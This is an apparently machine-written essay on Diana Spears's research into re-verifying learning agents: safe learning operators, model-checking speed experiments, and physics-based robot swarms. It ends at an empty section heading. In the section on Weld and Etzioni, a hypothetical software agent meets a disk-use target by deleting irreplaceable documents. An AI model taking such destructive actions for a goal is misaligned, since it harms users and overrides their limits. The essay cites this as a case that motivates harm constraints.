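# Diana Spears on verifying agents that learn

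## Diana Spears and the problem of checking an agent that learns

Diana F. Spears is a computer scientist who asked how a robot or program can keep learning after deployment and still obey rules that its designers proved it would follow. Such proofs were already common in safety-critical industry by the 1990s. A designer writes down the agent's plan, meaning the situations it can be in and what it may do in each, and a computer searches through everything the plan allows to confirm, for example, that a forbidden action never occurs. But when the agent learns, its plan changes, and the proof applies only to the old plan.

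Although the new plan may well be fine, someone has to check it again to know, and that can take far longer than an agent in the field can wait. Spears's main answer is *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), in which she proves that some kinds of learning can never break certain rules and gives fast checks for the rest.

Spears rejects forbidding agents to learn once they are in use, though this would avoid the whole problem, because no designer can foresee everything an agent will meet. She also expected machines to adapt themselves in places where a mistake would spread. Her largest example is an American blackout of 1991, which she takes from a *New York Times* report. New York's electric utilities could not meet demand, and AT&T tried to help by putting its own generators on the local grid, which caused a local overload. AT&T lost its own power, its regional network broke down, the failure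 spread to communications across the country and to air traffic control, and air travel stopped nationwide. People made that adaptation by hand, but Spears thought software agents would increasingly make such changes.

Her curriculum vitae (2009) shows that she came to the subject indirectly. She took a degree in fine arts in 1974, worked as a data analyst at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center from 1977 and as a research scientist at what is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology from 1980, and joined the artificial intelligence centre of the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington in 1986. While there, she finished a doctorate at the University of Maryland in 1990. The laboratory gave the Asimovian paper a publication award in 2001, the year she left for the University of Wyoming. She was an associate professor there until 2008, and then ran a company in Laramie called Swarmotics.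 The CV lists "safe learning" among her main interests, along with robot swarms, the subject of much of her later work, and she was still arguing for safe learning in a 2014 interview. Her papers appear under three names. She published as Diana F. Gordon up to about 2002, then as Diana Gordon-Spears and as Diana Spears. *Agent Technology from a Formal Perspective* (2005), which she edited with Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues, lists her as Gordon-Spears among the editors and as Spears on her own chapter.

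Her doctoral thesis was about inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to generalise from cases it has seen to cases it has not. Spears and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, give the example of a learner that sees a small blue cube stay put on a table and a small red sphere roll off. If it prefers to describe things by size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable. If it can use only shape, it will conclude that cubes are. Both conclusions fit the evidence, but they disagree about a small blue sphere. The paper separates representational bias, which fixes the hypotheses a learner can express, from procedural bias, which fixes the order in which it tries them. Choosing a bias is then a search one level above the search for a hypothesis. PREDICTOR, a program Spears wrote in 1990, carried out this search while it learned.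 It narrowed its range of hypotheses where it could and widened it where it had to, and it decided which to do by asking about examples it chose. With a narrower range, it needed fewer examples to learn from but had to ask more questions. The aims of this work are accuracy, efficiency and readability. The 1995 paper draws no connection to safety or verification, and any connection suggested here would be a guess.

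### From Asimov's First Law to rules a computer can check

Spears does draw a connection to a different paper, Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). Isaac Asimov's First Law, from his fiction of the 1940s, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni treated it as a research problem. They imagine a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway, and a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. They ask how to formalise "harm", how an agent can avoid it without an impossible amount of computation, what should give way when a goal conflicts with avoiding harm, and when an agent should stop people from harming themselves.

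Their own proposal is more modest, and restricts what the agent can regard as harm to a short list of conditions. They judged two broader approaches intractable. With a full scale of better and worse outcomes, the agent might have to examine every possible plan to find the best, and the other approach required it to prove each action harmless in a general logic of time. Under a constraint they call "dont-disturb", the agent must not make a given condition false, such as the condition that every document either still exists or has a copy on tape. This constraint overrides orders. If the planner considers an action that would violate it, such as deleting a paper with no backup, it has to drop the action or find a way to avoid the damage, here by copying the file first. Under a weaker type, "restore", the agent has to tidy up afterwards, but an order can override this. A dont-disturb constraint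 covers only new damage, so if one of a user's private files is already open to everyone, the agent need not protect it.

All of this assumes that the agent has complete and correct information and that only its own actions change the world. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that they raise more questions than they answer, and they describe their main contribution as a call to arms. Their planner does not learn. It takes the constraints into account when it builds each plan and does not change the plan afterward.

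Spears took up this call, focusing on agents whose plans change. She agrees that the First Law is too general to implement and that someone has to turn it into specific rules that can be tested on a system, such as "Never delete a user's file." Each rule is a property, a precise statement that every action sequence allowed by the plan must satisfy. A guarantee then covers only the harms that someone thought to write down, but without specific rules a computer has nothing to check.

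An adaptive agent changes its own plan by learning while it is in use. Spears calls such an agent "Asimovian" if it can verify, reasonably efficiently, whether user-defined properties still hold after it has adapted. The definition does not mention harm or human beings, so a factory controller that can quickly recheck its tolerances after each change to its plan qualifies. Speed is part of the definition, so an agent that needs a week to confirm that its new plan is safe does not qualify. She also calls these agents APT, for "adaptive, predictable and timely".

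### Verify, deploy, learn, reverify

The agents Spears has in mind go through a cycle that starts with producing their plans. A person can write the plans, or an evolutionary algorithm can generate them in simulation by making small changes to a population of candidates and keeping the offspring that perform well. A plan that performs well can still break a rule, so before deployment, when there is no great hurry, the designers verify each plan against the properties and repair it if it fails. Then the agents go into the field.

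There they carry out their plans and learn as needed to cope with unexpected events or slowly changing surroundings. Spears assumes that learning makes one elementary change at a time, such as deleting one transition between two states of the plan. She calls such a change a learning operator. Reverification follows each change. If the properties hold, the agents carry on with the new plan. If one fails, the check returns a counterexample, an action sequence that the new plan allows and the property forbids, which helps in choosing a different operator or some other repair. The cycle repeats for as long as the agents run.

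Spears concentrates on reverification and leaves repair aside, calling it an important topic for future research. This is a large omission, because an agent whose new plan fails can't always go back to its old one. If it was learning because a part had broken, it may no longer be able to carry out the old plan.

When several agents work together, one of them also has to run the cycle. Spears considers two arrangements. In the first, all the agents follow a single joint plan, and the agent with the most computing power maintains it and sends copies to the others. In the second, each agent keeps and changes its own plan, and the agents take turns learning. The agent with the most computing power then has to recombine all the plans after every change before it can check anything.

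### Two rovers and a lander

Spears explains her approach through an imaginary mission modelled on Pathfinder, the NASA craft that put a rover on Mars. In her version, a lander, L, has two rovers. The far rover, F, explores and collects samples and data. The intermediary, I, takes these from F to L, which transmits data to Earth.

Each agent's plan is a finite-state automaton, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions allowed in each, and the conditions for moving between them. F can be collecting or delivering, I can be receiving or delivering, and L can be transmitting, pausing or receiving. The conditions for moving may depend on what the other agents do, which each agent observes or learns by message. When rover I is delivering, for instance, its only allowed action is I-deliver. If L transmits at the same time, I stays in the delivering state and delivers again at the next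 step. If L receives or pauses, I returns to its receiving state. An agent's own action and the actions it observes always determine exactly one next state.

The plan does not determine which allowed action an agent takes. When F is in its collecting state, it may collect or deliver, and the automaton does not include whatever decides between them, perhaps a sensor reading. A plan S represents the set of all infinite action sequences that start in an initial state and satisfy the conditions. A property P holds of the plan, written S ⊨ P, only if every one of those sequences satisfies it. This makes the eventual guarantee stronger, because it covers every choice the plan allows the agents.

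Spears works with two kinds of property. An invariance property is a rule that something never happens. Her example, P1, is that rover I never delivers while L is transmitting, so that the lander does not have to take in new data while sending off old:

P1 = □ ¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)

The notation is linear temporal logic, a logic of events along a single line of time. The box means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A response property is a rule that whenever a trigger happens, a given response eventually follows. In P2 the trigger is a delivery by F, and the response is that L receives:

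P2 = □ (F-deliver → ◇ L-receive)

Here the diamond means "eventually", after some finite number of steps with no limit on how many. P2 does not mention rover I, so L can satisfy it by executing L-receive whether or not F's samples have reached the lander. A proof of P2 therefore does not show that the samples arrive.

Neither property concerns one agent alone, so checking them means combining the three plans into a product plan. A state of the product plan is a triple, one state for each agent, and the whole group moves from one triple to another when each agent's own condition for its part of the move is met. Spears gives the beginning of one sequence that the product plan allows:

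| Step | States of F, I and L | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | collecting, receiving, transmitting | F-collect, I-receive, L-transmit |
| 2 | delivering, receiving, receiving | F-deliver, I-receive, L-receive |
| 3 | delivering, receiving, transmitting | F-deliver, I-receive, L-transmit |
| 4 | delivering, delivering, receiving | F-deliver, I-deliver, L-receive |

Neither property has been violated so far. I delivers only at step 4, when L is receiving, and L receives one step after F's delivery at step 3. But these are four steps of one sequence, and the properties concern all possible sequences. Spears remarks that most readers would find it difficult or impossible to determine whether the properties hold by looking at the three diagrams, even though the diagrams are small. Her model checker found that the product plan satisfies P1 and P2.

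If the lander's transmitter is damaged, learning might delete the action L-transmit from its plan. Spears proves that this kind of change is harmless, so no check is needed. But adding a single action can do harm, even if it makes sense for the lander. Suppose that L, to clear a backlog, became able to transmit from its receiving state as well. At step 4 rover I can only deliver, and L could now transmit at the same time, so P1 would no longer hold.

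Model checking finds such things by exhaustive search. To check an invariance property, it starts from each initial state, visits every joint action that is reachable (able to occur in some run from there), and checks whether any is forbidden. A response property takes more work because no single moment can violate it, since L might still receive later. A run violates P2 if F delivers and L never receives afterwards. Because the plan has finitely many states, a run that goes on forever must eventually enter a loop. The checker therefore builds a second, small automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that break the rule, combines it with the plan, and searches for a reachable loop on which the rule stays broken. If it finds none, the property holds. Spears uses a version of the rule that covers only the first trigger in each sequence, because her algorithm requires a deterministic type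 of finite automaton, and none of that type can capture every breach of the full rule. She notes that the two versions can be equivalent in some circumstances, including all of her experiments.

The method had a good record. Spears cites a model checker that found an error in a system meant to protect buildings against earthquakes; the error would have made the shaking worse. The method's weakness is the number of states it must check. The rovers and the lander have 2, 2 and 3 states, so the product plan has up to 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. Each further agent multiplies that maximum by its own number of states. Adding ten two-state rovers raises it to 12,288, and adding twenty raises it to over twelve million. With n agents of k states each, the product has up to kⁿ joint states, so the work of checking grows exponentially with the number of agents.

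Researchers in verification had found ways to shrink such searches, and by 2000 one group had checked a system with 10¹²⁰ states. Spears complains that many of these techniques apply only to restricted kinds of system, few run without human help, and none suits a verified plan that learning has just altered. Methods for rechecking software after a change existed, including a fast one by Sokolsky and Smolka from 1994, but none covered a group of agents in which one member changes its own plan and so changes what the whole group may do.

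## Proofs that some kinds of learning cannot break a rule

If Spears could prove that a certain kind of change to an agent's plan never breaks a certain kind of rule, the agent could make that change in the field without spending time rechecking the plan. She introduced this idea in a 1998 conference paper, *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers*.

The conference paper covers two subjects that *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* leaves out. It has results for agents with a finite lifetime, whereas every action sequence in the later paper is infinite. It also covers learning that changes the vocabulary of actions, including abstraction, which replaces detailed terms with coarser ones. For instance, if the lander in Spears's Mars example merged "transmit" and "pause" into a single action called "not receiving", its plan would be simpler but would lack the terms to express P1, the rule that rover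 I never delivers while the lander transmits.

In the 2000 paper, Spears keeps the vocabulary fixed and studies changes to the transitions between states. She sets aside changes that only add or delete a state, because her properties are about actions and an extra state does not affect them until some transition leads to it.

### The learning operators

The plan for the lander, L, illustrates these changes. In its transmitting state, L may transmit or pause, and its next state also depends on what rover I does at the same time. If I receives, L goes to its receiving state after transmitting and to its pausing state after pausing. If I delivers, L stays in its transmitting state. The condition for going from transmitting to receiving is "I receives and L transmits".

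Spears starts from four elementary operators:

- Deleting removes a transition, such as the one from transmitting to receiving.
- Narrowing keeps a transition but lets fewer joint actions trigger it. L now stays in its transmitting state whenever I delivers. After narrowing, it might stay there only if I delivers and L pauses.
- Adding creates a transition where there was none. L has no transition from receiving to pausing, so learning could add one.
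- Widening lets more joint actions trigger an existing transition. L goes from receiving to transmitting if both L and I receive. Learning could let it make the same move if I receives and L transmits.

If M is the old condition and z is the set of joint actions being removed or added, narrowing replaces M with M ∧ ¬z, and widening replaces it with M ∨ z. Deleting is narrowing that leaves no actions in the condition, and adding is widening a condition that had none.

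The other operators move a condition from one transition to another transition out of the same state. A joint action that used to take the agent from state 1 to state 2 now takes it from state 1 to state 3. These operators first delete or narrow the old transition, then add or widen the new one. Spears calls the operator "stay" when the new transition leads back to the state it came from, so the agent stays there instead of moving on. She considers this operator especially useful. In her example, rover I is stuck at the lander and can't get back to F. It could give up its transition from delivering to receiving and keep delivering.

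She thinks any learning method for plans of this type will probably consist of such steps. Her own agents learn by evolution, but the proofs depend only on what has changed in the plan.

### Removing sequences is always safe

A learning operator is safe for a property if every plan that obeyed the property before the change still obeys it afterwards. Deleting and narrowing are safe for every property that Spears's logic can express.

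The result holds for response properties, and the proof is short, though Spears acknowledges that it is not intuitive. P2, for example, requires that after F delivers, L eventually receives. If learning deletes a transition between the delivery and the reception, it might seem that L could no longer reach the response.

For any infinite action sequence that the new plan allows, there is a path of states from an initial state along which the agents' actions satisfy the condition of each transition they take. Learning has only taken things away, so the old plan already had each of these transitions, with a condition at least as wide, and allowed the same sequence. The designers had verified that every sequence the old plan allows obeys the property, so every sequence the new plan allows obeys it too.

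Deleting or narrowing changes a plan S into a plan S′ with seq(S′) ⊆ seq(S), where seq(S) is the set of infinite sequences that S allows. So if S ⊨ P, then S′ ⊨ P.

For P2, the verified plan had a reception on every endless path that followed a delivery. Deleting one path does not remove the receptions from the others.

Spears proves that adding transitions never removes a sequence (Theorem 1), and neither does widening a condition (Theorem 2). As a corollary, deleting transitions and narrowing conditions are safe, but adding and widening have no such guarantee because they can bring in sequences that nobody has checked. In the simplest counterexample, a plan obeys "never p" until learning adds a reachable transition whose condition is p.

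The proof needs no search and holds for plans of any size, so an agent that has just deleted an action from a plan with a billion joint states doesn't have to compute anything to recheck the plan.

### Moving a condition

Moving a condition removes some sequences and adds others, so the argument above covers only half of the change. For the other half, Spears has to treat invariance and response properties separately.

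By Theorem 3, an operator is safe for every invariance property exactly when it cannot make any new state or action reachable. If nothing new becomes reachable, every action in the new plan's sequences was already reachable in the old plan, where the designers had established that no reachable action was forbidden. Conversely, if an operator can make a new action reachable, it can turn a plan that satisfies the rule forbidding only that action into one that violates it.

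The theorem covers kinds of change rather than individual uses of them. Adding a transition may do no harm in a particular plan, but an agent cannot know this without checking.

Suppose learning moves a joint action from the transition between states 1 and 2 to one between states 1 and 3. The agents could already take that action in state 1. If a transition from 1 to 3 existed before, they could also already reach state 3 and everything beyond it. Widening as the second step is therefore safe for invariance properties. "Stay" is safe for the same reason, even if it has to create the loop, because agents in state 1 have already reached state 1. But if the second step adds a transition to some other state, that state may have been unreachable before, and the agents may go on from there to do things that the original check did not cover.

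Response properties are harder to preserve because they depend on the order of events as well as on which events can occur. An operator that can introduce a sequence with a new endlessly repeating part cannot be guaranteed safe for response properties (Theorem 4). The trigger might occur before the repeating part, with no response either before that part or within it. No operator that includes an adding or widening step can therefore be guaranteed safe for these properties, since an added transition can close a new loop and a widened one may already be part of a loop.

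Spears illustrates this with the rule "every a is eventually followed by d". In the old plan, b can take the agent to state 2. There, e leaves it in state 2, while a takes it to state 3, after which d always follows eventually. Learning deletes the transition from state 2 to state 3 and moves its condition to the loop at state 2. Now a also leaves the agent in state 2, so the plan allows b followed by an endless repetition of a, in which d never occurs. Yet no new state or action has become reachable, so every invariance property that held before still holds.

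For changes to a single plan, whether it belongs to one agent or is a joint plan that a whole group follows, the results are these:

| Change | Invariance properties | Response properties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or narrow a transition | safe | safe |
| Delete an allowed action from a state | safe | safe |
| Delete or narrow one transition, then widen another | safe | no guarantee |
| Stay | safe | no guarantee |
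| Delete or narrow one transition, then add another | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Add or widen a transition | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Add an allowed action to a state | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Where the table has "no guarantee", the agent has to reverify, and Spears developed faster checks for those cases. She emphasizes the invariance column because many important applications need to test only invariance properties. The pattern is not encouraging for learning, though, because an agent gets the full guarantee only when it learns to do less than before, and learning to do something new always requires a check.

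### When each agent changes its own plan

When the agents learn separately, their product plan must still satisfy the rules. A change to one agent's plan may cause a different kind of change in the product plan.

A joint transition requires a joint action that satisfies every agent's condition at once. Suppose one agent goes from state 1 to state 2 on joint action d, and another agent stays in its own state on b but not on d. No joint action satisfies both conditions, so the product plan has no transition in which the first agent moves and the second stays. If the first agent widens its condition to "d or b", it adds no transition to its own plan. But b now satisfies both agents' conditions, so the product plan gains a transition, which can make new joint states reachable.

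"Stay" has a similar problem. The agent that learns stays in its state, but the others leave theirs, so the group's joint state changes.

As a result, the guarantees for invariance properties no longer hold for deleting then widening, narrowing then widening, or "stay". The guarantees for deleting and narrowing still hold. A joint sequence has to satisfy every agent's plan, so if one plan allows fewer sequences, the group cannot gain any. For these changes, no one even needs to rebuild the product plan, however many agents are learning separately.

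The rovers and the lander show how a guarantee can fail. Suppose L deletes its transition from transmitting to receiving and moves the condition to the loop at transmitting, so that after transmitting it stays in that state. In L's own plan, this makes nothing new reachable. Spears notes that it does make a new joint state reachable, with both rovers delivering and L transmitting. She does not continue the run, but the rovers' plans determine how it can go on:

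| Step | States of F, I and L | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | collecting, receiving, transmitting | F-deliver, I-receive, L-transmit |
| 2 | delivering, delivering, transmitting | F-deliver, I-deliver, L-transmit |
| 3 | collecting, delivering, transmitting | F-collect, I-deliver, L-transmit |

Under the old plan, step 1 would have taken L to its receiving state, where it can only receive. Now L is still in its transmitting state at step 2 and may transmit again. Rover I must deliver, and P1 forbids those two actions together.

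Step 3 can also repeat forever, because I stays in its delivering state as long as L transmits, L stays in its transmitting state as long as I delivers, and F can keep collecting. F delivered at step 1, but in this run L never receives, so P2 fails too. Changing one transition, which was harmless in the lander's own plan, has broken both rules.

Spears's example of the stuck rover raises a different problem. She notes that for I to keep delivering, its delivering state has to become an initial state. But L may start in its transmitting state, so the first joint action could break P1. The new initial state causes this problem, and none of the four theorems covers that kind of change.

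### Runs that get stuck and plans that allow nothing

All of these proofs cover only infinite sequences. If the agents reach a point where the plan provides no next state, the run stops, and the property does not have to hold for it. Learning can therefore "preserve" a response property by stopping runs before the response would have come.

Suppose L deletes its transition from transmitting to receiving and this time does not replace it. At the start of the mission, F may still deliver while I receives and L transmits. L then has no next state, so it will never receive even though F has delivered, which is just what P2 should prevent. But this run does not count because it is finite, so the corollary about deletion still applies and P2 holds for the new plan.

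Spears rules out stuck runs by assuming that the learner keeps every plan complete, which means that the agent always has a next state, whatever the other agents do. Moving a condition keeps a plan complete, because any joint action that no longer triggers one transition triggers another.

Deleting a transition, however, usually leaves a gap, and L can close the one in this example in two ways. It can stop transmitting altogether in that state, which amounts to deleting an allowed action, so the full guarantee applies. Or it can move the condition to another transition, which carries only weaker guarantees. So when agents respond to each other and their plans have to be complete, the strongest result in the paper covers an agent that gives up one of its own options, but not one that ignores something another agent does.

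Spears says that deleting an action keeps a complete plan complete, but this is true only if the state allows another action. Rover I, for example, can only deliver when it is in its delivering state, so deleting that action would leave it stuck.

She also treats completeness as part of executing a plan rather than verifying it, so she does not enforce it in her experiments. This causes little trouble for invariance properties because, if the old plan was complete, everything the agents do before they get stuck was also possible under that plan and covered by the original check. But it matters a great deal for response properties, because agents that get stuck may never produce the required response.

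In the extreme case, learning removes every infinite sequence from a plan. The plan then obeys every property, even two that contradict each other, because it has no sequence that could break either. Spears calls such a plan useless and requires the learner to check that it has not produced one. The 2000 paper doesn't say how to do this check, though she was working on fast methods.

The check for emptiness would not be enough on its own, because a plan with a single infinite sequence left would pass no matter how many other runs got stuck. A complete plan with at least one initial state does not need the check, because the agents can always take another step.

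A complete plan can still be a bad one. If L gives up L-transmit because its transmitter is damaged, it can pause instead, so its plan remains complete. P1 then holds trivially because L never transmits, but no data reach Earth. The designers might want a rule that L always remains able to transmit later. Linear temporal logic cannot express that rule, because it evaluates each sequence separately and so can require L to transmit but cannot require that transmitting remain possible. Deleting is safe only for rules that this logic can express.

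## Experiments on checking speed and on robot swarms

When learning adds or widens a transition, Spears has no proof that the new plan is still safe, so the agent has to check it. A full check searches the whole plan again, even if learning changed only a small part of it. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Spears gives two ways to avoid most of this work. The restart check begins the search where learning changed the plan. The short test works only when learning widens a transition, and it examines only the newly allowed actions.

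### Restarting the search at the change

Spears stores each plan as a table with a row for each state and a column for each joint action. Each entry gives the next state, or zero if the plan does not allow that action in that state. In the table for the lander L, the entry for the state "transmitting" and the joint action "F collects, I receives, L transmits" is "receiving". Each learning step in her experiments changes one entry.

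If the agents keep separate plans, the first step is to update the product plan. With three agents of 45 states each and 12 joint actions, the product table has 45³ × 12 = 1,093,500 entries. A change to one entry in one agent's plan affects only one column of this table, in the rows for joint states that include the state whose entry changed. Spears's algorithm recomputes only those 45² = 2,025 entries.

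The restart check then selects the affected joint states that the original check had reached. It starts from them, takes the changed action as its first step, then searches onward like a full check. This is sound for invariance and response properties because a changed transition cannot affect what the agents did before they reached it. Spears does not extend the guarantee to rules that require something to have happened earlier, such as "every delivery by I comes after a delivery by F".

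For an invariance property, the search can skip most of the actions that the original check visited, because they have already passed. It can't skip them for a response property, because the order of events matters. A new route into a part of the plan that was already checked may include a trigger that never gets its response.

The restart check is complete for invariance properties. For response properties it can give false alarms, though it gave none in Spears's experiments. Her model checker uses a version of the rule that covers only the first trigger in a sequence, and a search that starts partway through cannot identify the first trigger. In the worst case, the change leads to every other joint state, so the restart check must search as much as a full check.

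### Testing only the newly allowed actions

Widening a condition in a single plan makes no new state reachable, so only the newly allowed actions need testing. The plan can be one agent's or a joint plan that the whole group follows. This shorter test does not work when agents keep separate plans, because widening can then create a new transition in the product plan.

For an invariance property, the short test approves the change if the original check never reached the state where the transition starts, or if none of the new actions is forbidden. The test is sound and complete.

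For a response property, the test also has to consider whether the rule relied on this transition to provide a response. Call the old condition y and the set of newly allowed actions z:

- If every action in y is a response, an earlier trigger may have depended on it. The test approves the change only if every action in z is also a response and none is a trigger.
- If y includes an action that is not a response, the old plan already let the agents pass this point without responding, and every run still obeyed the rule. The test approves the change if z contains no trigger.

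The test is sound because a new run differs from an old one only where an action from z replaces one from y. But it ignores the rest of the plan, which may contain a response, so it is not complete.

The example of the rovers and the lander shows how a false alarm can arise. Suppose they follow a joint plan and have reached the state where F and I are delivering and L is receiving. When F delivers, I delivers and L receives, F moves to its collecting state, and I and L end up in their receiving states. Now learning widens the condition so that L may pause instead of receiving. P1, which forbids I to deliver while L transmits, still holds, and the change passes the test for invariance properties. But it fails the test for P2, which requires L to receive eventually after F delivers, because F's delivery counts as a new trigger and pausing is not receiving. P2 still holds, however, because L's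 next state is its receiving state, where it can only receive.

Spears suggests running a more thorough check whenever the short test rejects a change. This would eliminate the false alarms and keep the speed whenever the short test approves. It would also let the agent learn changes that add triggers, which the short test always rejects.

### The timing study

Spears timed these methods on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation. Each run used 12 joint actions and three randomly generated plans, all with 25 states or all with 45. She used five invariance properties and five response properties, with six runs for each property, so every average covers 30 runs. She gave all the methods she compared the same plans and the same changes.

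In one experiment, the agents kept separate plans and learning changed a random entry in one of them. In the other, they followed a joint plan and learning widened a random condition. These are the average times for 45-state plans, in seconds, including any time spent on forming or updating a product:

| Change | Property | Full check | Restart check | Short test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random entry | invariance | 0.405 | 0.0011 | does not apply |
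| Random entry | response | 0.771 | 0.093 | does not apply |
| Widened condition | invariance | 0.205 | 0.000003 | 0.000002 |
| Widened condition | response | 2,871 | 2,424 | 0.000006 |

For the random changes, these totals are the sums of the separate times Spears reports for forming the product and for searching it. Some of her combined figures do not match their parts. For example, the two parts of the full invariance check at 25 states add up to 0.056 seconds, but she gives the total as 0.341 seconds.

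With the restart check, the search after a random change was about 400 times as fast as a full search for invariance properties. For response properties it was only about twice as fast, as one would expect when the search has to repeat earlier work. Most of the time saved for response properties came from updating the product instead of rebuilding it.

The most striking result is in the last row, where a full check took almost 48 minutes and the short test took six millionths of a second. Spears reports this as a half-billion-fold speedup.

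Part of that ratio probably arises because the full check continued past the first error and found an average of 12,553 per run, while the short test only had to approve or reject the change. Finding errors in a response property is slow because, for each state in which a trigger has not yet been followed by its response, the checker starts another search for a loop back to that state. If there are B such states, the work can grow to B + 1 times that of a single pass. After the random changes, which happened to cause no errors, a full check of plans of the same size took only 0.77 seconds.

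Spears does not report how long a full check would take if it stopped at the first error. Such a check would still have to combine the joint plan with the automaton for the rule, which alone took 0.70 seconds, over 100,000 times as long as the short test. So the short test would still be much faster, though perhaps not half a billion times faster. Its running time also did not grow with the number of states, because it depends only on the actions in the condition and in the rule.

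For response properties after widening, the restart check took 2,424 seconds and the full check took 2,871, a difference that was not statistically significant. The restart check found as many errors as the full check, so it probably spent most of its time on the same extra searches.

The short test was fast but produced many false alarms. It was wrong in 33 percent of cases at 25 states and 50 percent at 45, and because the test is sound, every error was a rejection of a safe change. At both sizes it rejected 22 of the 30 changes, or 73 percent. If the error rates also refer to all 30 runs, 10 of the 22 rejections were false at 25 states and 15 of the 22 at 45.

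Spears argues that the speed makes up for much of this, because an agent could try many changes in turn until one passed, in far less time than a single full check takes. The argument is convincing if many different changes would work, but less so if a part has broken and only one or two changes would let the agent carry on, since the test may reject those.

The random plans also limit what the study can show. Spears removed every action that contained a trigger, so that each plan would obey its response property before learning. The property therefore held at the start only because no trigger ever occurred. A working plan like the rovers' has many triggers and responses, and its false alarm rate could be quite different. Every run also had three agents, so the study did not measure how checking time grows with the number of agents, and this growth is the main difficulty with model checking.

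### Swarms that move as if under physical forces

The product plans of large swarms would be far too big to search, so Spears worked on another way to make their behaviour predictable. She did this with William Spears, a computer scientist who had also helped her see which rules the restart check could handle. In their method, physicomimetics, each robot moves as if simple physical forces acted between it and its neighbours, so methods from physics can help to predict what the swarm will do.

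The original application was a swarm of tiny aircraft that would spread out into a regular grid and act together as one large radar antenna. Spears, Spears and colleagues (2004), in *Distributed, Physics-Based Control of Swarms of Vehicles*, describe the force between robots i and j as

F = G mᵢ mⱼ / rᵖ

Here r is the distance between two robots, the m's are their masses, and G and p are numbers the designer chooses. The force pushes the robots apart if they are closer than a chosen distance R and pulls them together if they are farther apart. It never exceeds a maximum, Fmax, and it is zero beyond 1.5R, so each robot responds only to those nearby. Friction slows the robots so they can settle.

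In the standard simulation, R is 50, G is 1,200, p is 2, and the masses and Fmax are all 1. Two robots 60 units apart attract each other with a force of 1,200/60², or about 0.33. At 40 units they repel each other with a force of 0.75. At 30 units the formula gives 1.33, but Fmax limits the force to 1. At 80 units they exert no force on each other.

These forces are enough to make hexagons. Two robots settle 50 units apart. A third is drawn to a point 50 units from both, which makes an equilateral triangle. Six such triangles fit around one robot, and their outer corners form a hexagon. Each robot only has to sense the distance and direction of its neighbours. It needs no map, leader or information about the overall pattern.

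Spears and colleagues started 200 simulated robots in a tight cluster and let them move for 1,000 steps. The robots formed a good hexagonal grid, but it had a flaw near the middle and an irregular outline. To measure the grid's quality, the researchers compared the directions of lines between pairs of robots, which in a perfect grid differ by multiples of 60 degrees. The average error over 40 runs was 5.6 degrees, compared with 15 degrees at the start. In another simulation, they removed 50 of 99 robots in three stages, and the grid shrank but kept its structure.

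Several robots often gathered at the same point of the grid, about 2.5 on average, which gives the swarm spare robots. To find out when such clusters would break up, the researchers lowered G gradually. The clusters hardly changed until G fell to about 700, and they had broken up completely by the time it reached 600. The researchers had expected the clusters to shrink steadily, and they compare what happened to a solid melting.

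They explained it by considering two robots at the centre of a hexagon with one robot at each corner. The two central robots push each other apart with force Fmax. If one of them starts to leave through the gap between two corners, four of the six outer robots push or pull it back, each with a force of (√3/2)G/Rᵖ along its path. The other two have no effect in that direction. The total force holding the robot in place is therefore 2√3 G/Rᵖ, and the cluster breaks up when this falls below Fmax. The critical value of G is

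Gₜ = Fmax Rᵖ / (2√3)

For R = 50 and the other standard settings, this gives 722. The average over ten simulated runs was 687. The observed values were within 6 percent of the predictions across settings whose predicted values spanned about four orders of magnitude.

The formula does not contain the number of robots, because each robot responds only to its neighbours. A designer can therefore use it for a swarm of any size, whereas model checking becomes harder with each added robot. But the formula predicts only the approximate point at which clusters break up, and does not show that every possible run satisfies a safety property. When the simulated swarm had to get around obstacles, for example, the formation sometimes broke apart, and robots could become permanently separated from the rest.

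The model also treats robots as points and leaves out collisions and the limits on how a real vehicle can turn or stop. Strong repulsion can keep robots apart, but Spears and colleagues note that guaranteeing against collisions requires modeling them separately. For disturbances severe enough to distort the formation's outline, they recommend adding methods for monitoring and steering the swarm. Diana and William Spears had worked on such methods in 1999 with two verification researchers, Oleg Sokolsky and Insup Lee.

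The team also built seven robots from inexpensive kits. Each had infrared sensors on a rotating head and ran the same program. The desired spacing was 23 inches, and the researchers used their theory to set G to 270. From random starting positions, the robots formed a hexagon ten times in a row, taking about seven rounds of sensing and moving each time. They ended up 20.5 to 26 inches apart, an error only slightly larger than that of their sensors. In a second experiment, again with ten runs, they formed a hexagon and moved toward a light, covering about a foot in 13 rounds.

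The robot results show that the method works on cheap hardware with imperfect sensors, but ten successes in ten attempts are too few to establish that it is highly reliable. They are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in four.

Other behaviours, such as surveillance, use the same approach. The simulated robots repel each other and the walls and spread through an area like a gas. If some are lost, the rest still fill the space. *An Overview of Physicomimetics* (Spears, Spears and colleagues, 2005) groups the swarm behaviours by their resemblance to solids, liquids and gases.

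### Supervising a team that loses a robot

Between 2000 and 2004, Spears also published several papers with Kiriakos Kiriakidis on a method closer to her work on verification. It uses supervisory control theory to treat a team of robots as a system that moves from state to state as events occur. A supervisor monitors the events and blocks any that would lead the team to break the rules. It can block controllable events, such as a robot starting a task, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a robot breaking down.

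Blocking an event removes action sequences and adds none, which is the kind of change Spears had proved safe. But a supervisor designed for a full team may not suit the team that remains after a robot drops out. Gordon-Spears and Kiriakidis (2004) address this case in *Reconfigurable robot teams*. Their supervisor acts only through controllable events, but its structure adapts when uncontrollable ones occur. After robots switch offline, learning and verification restore supervision of the team. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* gives no method for repairing a plan that fails its check.

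Other researchers have since applied supervisory control to swarms. In *Supervisory Control of Robot Swarms Using Public Events*, Lopes, Trenkwalder and colleagues describe its use to generate controllers that are "correct by construction", meaning that the way they are built ensures they meet their formal specification.

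## Her public case for safe learning, and later research

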